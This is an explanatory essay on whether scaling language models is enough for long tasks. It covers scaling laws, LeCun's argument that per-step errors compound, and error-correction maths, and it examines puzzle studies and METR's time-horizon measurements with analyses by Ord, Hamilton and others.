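# How far scaling language models goes, and how much error correction they need besides

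## What does it mean to say that scaling is enough?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies build these models by fitting a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, to an enormous body of writing. For several years, the most reliable way to get a better model has been to use a larger network, more writing and more computing power. Some researchers hold that continuing to scale these up will take language models most of the way to doing skilled human work. Others reply that a model that makes occasional mistakes will eventually ruin a long task unless something catches them. They disagree about what that requires. A second attempt or a set of tests might be enough, or it might take theory that nobody has yet.

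Much of this argument makes no progress because "scaling" can mean several things. A developer can expand the first stage of training, the later stages, or the computation the finished model uses on each task. People who report that scaling works, or that it has failed, often don't say which they mean.

### How a language model comes to repair a bug

Suppose a hotel's booking website loses every reservation that ends on the last day of a month, and the hotel asks a language model to fix the bug.

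The model only does *next-token prediction*. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. A small program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After a few dozen rounds, the added tokens form a corrected line of code. Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *On the future of language models*, compares one round to multiplying some large matrices together, which leaves plenty of room for looking up a stored pattern but little for new thinking.

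*Pretraining* is the first stage of training. The developer runs the network over a vast amount of text and gradually adjusts its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The text includes code, bug reports and repairs, so the network learns what repairs look like, but this stage doesn't reward it for producing repairs that work. A pretrained model may well continue a sloppy file with more sloppy code, because that is the likely continuation.

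*Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks* comes later. For example, the model tries to fix thousands of bugs, a computer checks each attempt with tests that somebody has written, and training makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely. This can start to improve the model only if it sometimes succeeds already. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) gives the example of a model that completes a 500-line change to a program once in a hundred tries. Training can reward that one success, the rate can climb to ten in a hundred and then ninety, and the developer can move on to 1,000-line changes.

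*Inference compute* is the computation used to run the finished model. The hotel can let the model write several pages of reasoning about the lengths of months before it changes the code, or have it produce thirty candidate repairs and keep one. Either way, the hotel pays more, and the model's parameters don't change.

*Prompt engineering* means choosing the words the model receives. The same model can repair code quite differently when told "fix the bug" than when told "write a test that reproduces the bug, then change as little as possible."

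The *harness*, also called a wrapper or scaffold, is the software around the model. A model only outputs text, so the harness opens files, runs tests, passes error messages back to the model and determines when to stop. Developers call the model and harness together an *agent* when they act over many steps. A simple harness is one short loop, while an elaborate one can have one copy of the model write a plan and hand each stage to a separate copy. Cotton-Barratt treats prompt engineering as the most basic kind of harness.

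The hotel's tests can also serve as a *checker*, which is anything outside the model that judges an output. *Error correction* means detecting a mistake and removing its effect before the job fails. For example, when a test fails, the harness can throw away the bad repair and request another.

### The scaling law

*Pure scaling*, or informally "dumb scaling", means improving a model only by adding parameters, data and training compute, without changing the method. The case for it is based on a measure that developers use to score pretraining, called *loss*. To calculate it, they take the probability the model gave to each token that came next in some test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A lower loss means better prediction.

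Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along smooth power laws, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The design of the network mattered much less, since with the number of parameters fixed, they could vary its proportions by a factor of 40 and change the loss only slightly. On that evidence, building larger networks starts to look like a research programme.

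Their advice on how to build bigger did not last. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that the two should grow in equal proportion. They put the disagreement down partly to a training schedule that the earlier team had held fixed, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. They also fitted the formula that most later discussion uses:

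L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable (many different words can follow "The guest asked for"). A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

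Gopher was an older model with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla to test their recipe, using about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The last row is a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training text, which would take about a hundred times the compute.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
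|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

So a hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the loss that training can remove, and lowers the total by about 6 per cent. Whether that is a lot depends on what the remaining half consists of, which the formula doesn't show. E, at 1.69, corresponds to giving the true next token a geometric average probability of about 18 per cent, and Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 to about 14 per cent. These probabilities are low mostly because language is varied, so E is not a rate of mistakes, and an ideal predictor of text could still repair the hotel's bug every time.

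The curve itself calls for caution. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates beyond the compute of the models it was fitted to. Kaplan and colleagues calculated in 2020 that their own equations must start to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. The power law also has no settled explanation. Kaplan's team acknowledged this, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the question as open. These problems haven't much troubled developers, who need the curve to hold for the next model and don't need the theory yet.

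### Why a falling loss does not tell you which jobs become possible

By the formula, Chinchilla's loss should be about 3 per cent below Gopher's. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across school and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as an improvement of more than 7 per cent over Gopher. You can't calculate that improvement from the difference in loss, so someone had to measure it by testing the model.

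One reason is that the loss is an average over every token in a large body of text. Nearly all the tokens in the hotel's code are easy to predict, but the repair depends on whether one comparison is "less than" or "less than or equal to". A model can start getting that token right while its average loss barely changes. Its average loss can also fall because it got better at predicting unrelated text, such as recipes.

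The scoring differs too. Loss gives partial credit, so it improves when a model raises the probability of the correct token from 5 to 30 per cent, even if most of the model's repairs still fail the tests. A later increase of the same kind may make the repairs succeed, so the test results alone can show no progress and then a sudden jump. A job with many steps makes this worse, because every step has to come out right (the arithmetic is in the next section).

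The Skeptic, one of two invented characters who debate in Patel's essay, complains that next-token prediction supplies very few useful examples of a job that lasts a month. People publish the finished program but seldom the month of false starts that led to it. A model might therefore predict published text superbly even though its training data contained hardly any record of the work that produced such text.

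Kaplan and colleagues, who discovered the scaling law for loss, wrote that it would be important to find out whether a lower loss leads to better performance on real language tasks. They also wrote that smooth improvement in the loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) takes its title from this contrast between predictable loss and abilities that are hard to predict. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* had to use measured benchmark scores to project how larger models would do on benchmarks, because the scaling laws for loss don't predict those scores.

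Neither camp can tell from the loss curve whether the next model will repair harder bugs, however smooth the curve or small the predicted fall in loss. Patel's Believer has a fair point when he answers the Skeptic that scores on a broad range of benchmarks have risen as models grew. But that evidence depends on what the benchmarks measure, which the Skeptic questions at once. He picks a few MMLU questions at random and finds that they mostly test memory.

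### Enough for what, and scaling of what?

Here, "enough" means enough for *advanced capabilities*, the reliable completion of long, open-ended professional and research work. Fixing the hotel's bug doesn't qualify, because someone has already said what is wrong and a test can show whether it's fixed. Running the booking system for a year would qualify, because the agent would have to work out which complaints matter, notice faults that nobody has reported and decide when to rebuild instead of patch, mostly without a test that shows whether it decided well. Cotton-Barratt names research and "executive capacity", the ability to form plans for changing things and carry them out, as the two most valuable kinds of work to automate, and expects both to be harder than giving expert advice.

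With the goal fixed, at least five different claims go about under the names "scaling is enough" and "scaling is not enough". In order of decreasing strictness they are:

1. Larger pretraining alone suffices. This is pure scaling in its strictest form.
2. Larger training of every kind suffices, including reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
3. Larger training of every kind suffices if the model may also spend more inference compute on each job.
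4. All of that suffices once the model sits in a simple, general harness, the same loop with the same tools and the same basic checks whether the job is a booking system or a chemistry project.
5. None of these suffices without new theory, such as a different kind of network or a different way of learning.

Each of the first four claims implies the ones after it. If pretraining alone is enough, then it is also enough with extra training, more inference compute and a harness that runs the model in a loop. The fifth claim denies the fourth, and therefore all four. To refute pure scaling, one has to show that ever larger pretrained models keep failing when used on their own. Showing that new theory is necessary takes much stronger evidence, because the best models would have to keep failing after every kind of training, with generous inference compute and a decent harness. Critics often offer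 the first kind of evidence for the second conclusion. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they credit scaling for the success of an agent that had heavy reinforcement learning and a test suite checking every move.

The fourth claim depends partly on what counts as "simple", and the boundary is blurry. A loop that runs whatever tests exist is simple, but a harness with forty hand-written rules about hotel calendars contains a human expert's knowledge, so its success would be weak evidence that scaling is enough.

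### Where the dispute came from

The distrust of hand-written rules predates language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own understanding into their programs and got a satisfying improvement, but a cruder method running on more hardware later did better.

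Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" singles out two methods as able to grow without limit, learning and search. Search is largely a way of spending computation when a system is used, which is now called inference compute. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search, and learning had little to do with it. The essay doesn't mention language models or claim that a big enough pretrained model will do everything, though people often cite Sutton for that view. If anything, the essay supports the second and third claims and counts against elaborate harnesses.

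In May 2020, four months after Kaplan's curves appeared, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, 117 times the size of its predecessor. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) took it as confirmation of an old and unpopular idea, that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning methods applied to varied experience on a huge scale. GPT-3, he wrote, was "trained in the dumbest way possible", yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. He was most impressed that the curve had kept going, as he had expected it to start bending before a model reached that size.

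Branwen comes closest in this history to advocating dumb scaling, but even he hedges. His answer to whether GPT is part of general intelligence at all was "Not the whole picture, but a big part". He expected large pretrained models to become components that developers plug into other systems, with reinforcement learning as a small addition on top. He also raised the problem discussed in the previous pages, asking how anyone can predict what will emerge and when.

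By the end of 2023 the two sides were arguing about different claims. Patel's Skeptic estimates that a model good enough to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more text than seems to exist, which is a serious objection to larger pretraining. The Believer answers that models can generate their own training material and learn from their rare successes, which is a defence of larger training of every kind. They first disagree directly when the Skeptic replies that nobody has shown reinforcement learning to add abilities that pretraining had not already put there. Patel himself gave a 70 per cent chance that "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances" would produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, able in his usage to automate most mental work) by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the Skeptic was right. His 70 per cent includes better algorithms, which pure scaling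 leaves out, so it is not an endorsement of pure scaling. He adds that if the self-generated data fails, the whole approach is in deep trouble.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) does better by asking separately whether scale will fix language models' weak reasoning and whether a harness will. It uses the ARC prize, a competition in visual puzzles that most clever people find fairly easy, with a winning mark of 85 per cent. It gives a 10 per cent chance that language models entirely on their own reach that mark before hybrid systems do, and a 60 per cent chance that the next generation of models reaches it with a harness made of a Python interpreter and a loop. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since only the first depends on beating hybrid systems. Still, someone who accepts both would say that scaling is probably enough if the harness counts as part of scaling, and probably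 not if it doesn't. The author later revised these odds and noted that a newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did much better on puzzles about rearranging blocks. The post had counted earlier models' poor results on those puzzles as evidence against general reasoning.

The same post contrasts Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected further scaling to bring current systems to human level, with François Chollet, who held that no amount of scaling would let a language model do an AI researcher's work. Their views are less opposed than they look, because Aschenbrenner's forecast also relied on "unhobbling", which means giving models tools and removing obvious handicaps. His well-known graph showed only the growth of the underlying models, but his claim was closer to the fourth than to the first.

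In 2023, Cotton-Barratt compared language models to a large workforce of fairly expert people who work very fast for a small fraction of the minimum wage, but who are "all a bit drunk" and only work from home. An employer would start by giving them jobs that tolerate occasional mistakes, and would have a strong incentive to find ways around the drunkenness, such as automated error checking. He estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost about 60 cents for an hour's worth of typing at mid-2023 prices. At that price, an employer can afford to have several other workers check the result.

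By drunkenness he means the gap between a pretrained model and the best predictor that anyone could build from all existing text, which itself approximates an ideal predictor of human writing. Larger models are less drunk because growth shrinks the two penalties in the scaling law. Patel thinks that a model whose loss fell all the way to E could automate most mental work. Cotton-Barratt agrees that the ideal predictor would be formidable, since predicting what an author will write is harder than being the author, but he thinks that no network of realistic size is likely to reproduce it perfectly. The best attainable predictor would probably share several of its strengths in a weaker form. He expects models that imitate human writing to level off somewhere near human ability, and expects anything beyond that to come from further training and harnesses.

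On his account, scaling reduces mistakes, and checking has to deal with those that remain. He guessed that the reliability problem could be overcome, given how much there is to gain, but allowed that reliability might be the one missing ability that keeps these workers out of the important jobs. How reliable they need to be depends on how many steps a job has and whether one bad step spoils the rest.

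## Do small errors doom long tasks?

The best-known argument that small errors doom long tasks comes from Yann LeCun, who made it in 2023 when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they continue from their own output. If each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows. LeCun allowed that training can reduce e but thought e could never reach zero, so he concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that the field needs a different design. He repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land.

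The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it is an open question whether real systems meet the formula's assumptions. It assumes that e stays constant, that errors are independent of one another, and that no error can be corrected later. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

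### How far a given error rate gets you

The same calculation works for the steps of a job, such as edits to a file or commands to a server. Steps are a more useful unit than tokens, because most tokens in a step could have been different without harm.

Write p = 1 − e for the accuracy of one step. A job of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. To find the longest job that succeeds with probability s, set p^n = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n ln(p) = ln(s). The longest job, called the *horizon*, is therefore

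H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula under the same simplifying assumptions that LeCun makes. For small e, the 50 per cent horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by e.

| Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 1 | less than 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
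| 0.1% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Suppose overhauling the hotel's booking system takes 200 edits, all of which have to be right. An agent that gets one edit in a hundred wrong will finish the job correctly 13 per cent of the time. If it gets only one in a thousand wrong, that rises to 82 per cent.

Sinha and colleagues use the table to show how much small gains in accuracy lengthen the jobs a model can finish, while pessimists use it to show how quickly success falls. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy would hardly show on an exam, yet it makes the horizon ten times longer. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so a model that goes from 99 to 99.5 to 99.75 per cent seems to be slowing down even though the jobs it can finish double in length each time. This partly answers the argument that the flattening loss curve makes further scaling pointless, but nobody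 has shown that halving the removable loss halves the mistakes on a job.

### Adding recovery to the formula

LeCun's formula has no room for an agent that makes a mistake and then fixes it. Suppose that the agent, its harness or a person repairs a fraction r of the errors before they do any damage. The rate of errors that survive is e(1 − r), and the horizon becomes

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e(1 − r))

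With a 1 per cent error rate and r = 0.9, one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, so the 50 per cent horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. A model that made a tenth as many errors but corrected none of them would have the same horizon.

In this formula, scale and error correction are substitutes, because only the product e(1 − r) matters. Catching 90 per cent of mistakes has the same effect as training a model that makes a tenth as many, so the developer should choose whichever costs less. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about these costs.

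In practice, e and r affect each other. A weak model's mistakes may be easy to catch because many of them crash the program, while a stronger model's remaining mistakes may be the ones that no test covers. In that case, r falls as e falls. But r could also rise as e falls, since a larger model may be better at spotting mistakes.

Part of LeCun's argument still holds. As long as some errors go uncorrected, so that e(1 − r) is above zero, the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task, however good the checking. But for the hotel's purposes, an agent with a horizon of ten million steps is not doomed to fail.

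### Are errors independent and final?

The argument that small errors doom long tasks fails when applied literally to each token, because current models can recover from errors. Suppose a model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and reaches the right answer four times out of five. If no error were recoverable, it could make one only about once in 224,000 tokens. Yet the reasoning that these models write often contains a mistake, followed by a remark that something is wrong and a better attempt. The probability of a wrong final answer rises and then falls, which couldn't happen if every error were final.

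A more careful version of the argument is about how likely a text is, not whether it is correct. If a model's next-token probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, its text becomes exponentially less probable, as human writing, than a person's text of the same length as that length grows. That is sound, but the hotel only needs a repair that works, even if no human would have typed it character for character. Long outputs may still take the model into situations unlike anything in its training text, and the mathematics doesn't show how well it performs there.

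One error can lead to more. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains that the network keeps no hidden state between tokens and recomputes everything from the text so far. It therefore has no separate record that a token was an unlucky pick. If a model analysing a chess game accidentally writes that White has lost the queen, the natural continuation is to analyse the game without the queen, because published chess books seldom make that mistake and almost never retract it partway through.

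Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. They had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and they rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. This effect, which they call *self-conditioning*, means that errors aren't independent, and it makes long tasks harder than LeCun's formula implies. However, models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect.

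Agents also have the advantage of getting feedback from their environment. When the hotel's agent makes a typing error in the code, the program fails to run, and the harness passes the error message to the model. Fixing the mistake takes one extra round. But if the agent deletes the table of reservations and there is no backup, the data is lost permanently. The n in LeCun's formula should count only the steps at which a mistake would go unnoticed or couldn't be undone, and that number may be far smaller than the number of steps in the job.

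### What imitation learning adds

The worry that one mistake leads to more is older than large language models. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, and picks a wrong action with probability e in the situations that the driver gets into. Over n steps, it makes a first mistake with probability at most ne. That mistake may put it at the edge of the road, where the driver never went. The recordings don't cover that situation, so the program may do the wrong thing at every remaining step. Since it takes up to n bad steps with probability up to ne, the expected total is up to n²e. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 bad steps, compared with 0.1 for a program that gets straight back on the road.

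In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program drives, the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the program also trains on her answers. After enough rounds, the expected total error grows in proportion to n instead of n². This holds only if the expert could recover from a single wrong action without much further error, because knowing what she would do next doesn't help after an irreversible mistake.

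Pretraining is a lot like learning from the good driver's recordings, because people publish few of their false starts. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is closer to DAgger. The model acts, ends up in situations caused by its own mistakes, and gets rewarded if it still finishes the task. However, it receives only a pass or fail at the end, while a learner in DAgger gets advice at every step. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest against models that have only been pretrained.

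Even there, the quadratic bound is a worst case, and a particular model may do much better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain copying can succeed on longer tasks without more demonstrations. This holds when the program trains with the same logarithmic loss as language models, the total reward for a task has a fixed ceiling, and the rule the program has to learn doesn't get more complicated as the task gets longer. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given and work out the worst that could follow, while Foster and colleagues look at how training reduces the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the task.

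### The Towers of Hanoi and the "illusion of thinking"

Puzzles are good tests of these ideas because one can count the steps. In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^d − 1 moves for d discs, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves without requiring any new idea.

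In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave this and three other puzzles to models that reason before they answer. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. As they neared the size at which they failed, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. When the researchers put the algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, they still failed at about the same size. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

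The horizon formula predicts a collapse, though. With a constant error rate of 1 per cent per move and no recovery, a model would solve five discs (31 moves) 73 per cent of the time, seven discs (127 moves) 28 per cent of the time and eight discs (255 moves) 8 per cent of the time. At ten discs, it would succeed about once in 30,000 attempts. A plot of success against the number of discs would show a steep drop, even though the model is no worse at any single move.

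Sinha and colleagues argue that the models fail in executing the plan, because they follow it correctly for many moves before they slip. That would explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since the models already had it. A system that divides the work into tiny steps has since made over a million correct Hanoi moves in a row, which also suggests that the obstacle was the puzzle's length and not its logic.

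Execution errors don't explain everything that Apple found. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Random slips at a steady rate wouldn't produce such a difference. It seems much more likely that the model had seen the first puzzle very often and couldn't work out the second. In a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen correctly objected that the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so Apple had marked models down for failing at impossible tasks. But the 11-move version does have a solution. Apple seems to have found both execution errors and an inability to work out the puzzle, and reported them as the same kind of failure.

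### METR's time horizons

Real jobs don't come with a known number of steps, so METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures them by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the *50 per cent time horizon*, the time that people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR does it. Its later suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a program that scores the result. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, usually about four attempts per task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 per cent of the tasks this didn't give a usable figure, so METR used an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve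 of success against human time. In the notation of METR (2026), the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. How long the model itself takes doesn't come into it. GPT-4's horizon on this measure is about 4 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR revised the suite in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth higher, at about tenfold per year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. By the step formula, a doubled horizon means half as many unrepaired errors per unit of work. We can't tell from this measurement whether the models made fewer errors or caught more of them, since a run that goes wrong and recovers counts the same as one that never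 went wrong.

### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's data could test something very like LeCun's formula. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50 per cent horizon is then the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length would square the probability of success, so an agent with an even chance of completing one day's work would have a one in four chance of completing two days' work.

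Under the proposal, every model's 80 per cent horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times its 50 per cent horizon, and its 99 per cent horizon should be about a seventieth of its 50 per cent horizon. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

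We can compare METR's results on its original suite for four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord discussed; OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5; and Claude Opus 4.5, the latest. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collected the figures for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 0.25 |
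| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min | 0.09 |

Ord thought the Sonnet result was close enough, given the noise. The other results are harder to attribute to noise, because all four ratios are too low and the misses get worse as the horizons get longer. Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice GPT-5's at a 50 per cent success rate, but only two minutes longer at 80 per cent.

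Some of this may be noise. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the Opus figure ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and at the bottom of that range Ord's rule would predict an 80 per cent horizon of 35 minutes, which isn't far from 27. But noise should push some of the ratios up as well as down, and none is above 0.322.

### Why the reliable horizon is so short

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the next simplest curve in survival analysis, the Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

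P(success) = exp(−(λt)^k)

Here λ sets the overall level of failure. If k = 1, the failure rate is constant and this reduces to Ord's model. If k is below 1, the rate falls during a task, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the human engineers.

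This persuaded Ord, who accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that the failure rate probably isn't constant. Under a Weibull curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.322^(1/k). With k = 0.6, a typical value by Ord's account, the ratio is 0.15, and the prediction for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to 44, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too high. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to that of humans, which would have explained the gap. But the fitted value was much like the other models', and he wrote that he was "pretty puzzled by this".

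Hamilton also found that more capable models had a much lower λ, but that k showed no clear relation to size. If that is right, scaling makes agents fail less often overall but doesn't give them the human pattern, in which someone who gets through the first stretch of a job rarely fails later. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting errors. He warns that the estimates rest on limited data, particularly for the weaker models.

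A falling failure rate also has a more mundane explanation, which Ord had raised in 2025. Tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for a model. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 24 hours. The agent's failure rate is constant throughout each task, but in the pooled results the 80 per cent horizon is about 41 minutes and the 50 per cent horizon about 3 hours 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.20. The failure rate seems to fall because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy. Pooling results from engineers of unequal skill would have the same effect on the human curve.

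These explanations are hard to tell apart with METR's data, because METR scores each attempt only as a pass or a fail. In these analyses, researchers inferred how an agent's failure rate changes during a task by comparing short tasks with long ones, which differ in other ways too.

Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on a task's length, a model's attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail in about 60 per cent of cases. The actual figure is 83 per cent. So a model tends to be either able or unable to do a particular task, which favours the explanation by unequal tasks. This is also evidence against the idea that failure is bad luck that could strike at any minute. If the agent can't fix the month-end bug because it misunderstands how the hotel counts nights, it will probably misunderstand on the next attempt too. Mistakes that recur like this are called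 *correlated errors*, and an r estimated from random slips will be too optimistic for them.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty for the models hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30. If the failure rate were constant, an agent that completed 90 per cent of two-minute tasks would complete only 21 per cent of half-hour ones. This finding may also bear on the puzzle of Opus 4.5. All four 80 per cent horizons in the table fall within this range, where success barely changes with length. A tiny difference in success therefore moves the horizon by many minutes, so none of the four figures is precise.

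The estimates are most uncertain at high reliability, where accuracy matters most for unsupervised work. For a model with Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 99 per cent horizon of about 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but Ord estimates that it gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long. METR has 228 tasks, and Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000.

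### Longer tasks and real work

METR's original chart ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR published its next results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that the old relation between human time and difficulty needn't hold for longer tasks, so a doubling on the new tasks may not mean the same as one on the old tasks.

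Benchmark tasks also come with clear instructions and a working scorer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. He finds that on this real work, models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

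Part of that gap comes from timing people with different expertise. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four. The extrapolated horizons are also uncertain, because Naam gets them from a rule of thumb that links a general capability index to METR's chart, not from running METR's tasks on the models.

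## What does scale deliver by itself?

When an agent fails one of METR's tasks, it may have lacked knowledge, chosen a bad plan or made a mistake in carrying out a good one. Sinha and colleagues wanted to know how model size affects mistakes of the third kind, so they gave the model all the knowledge and the whole plan in advance in their running-total task.

### Adding up a list of numbers

The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total that starts at zero, and reports the new total. Since the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it can only go wrong in the execution.

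The researchers gave this task to two families of openly available models: Qwen3, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion. They told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. Models from one family have much the same design and training, so comparing them is a reasonable test of the effect of size alone.

All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, so an exam made up of single steps would have rated the rest about equal. Over many turns they separated. The larger models kept flawless runs going for much longer, and the gain from each increase in size didn't seem to shrink. (The researchers declined to fit a scaling law to four sizes.)

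But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the horizon formula, a model with 99 per cent accuracy on every turn would take 69 turns to fall to that level. Qwen3-32B must have averaged 95.5 per cent or less, although it started close to 100.

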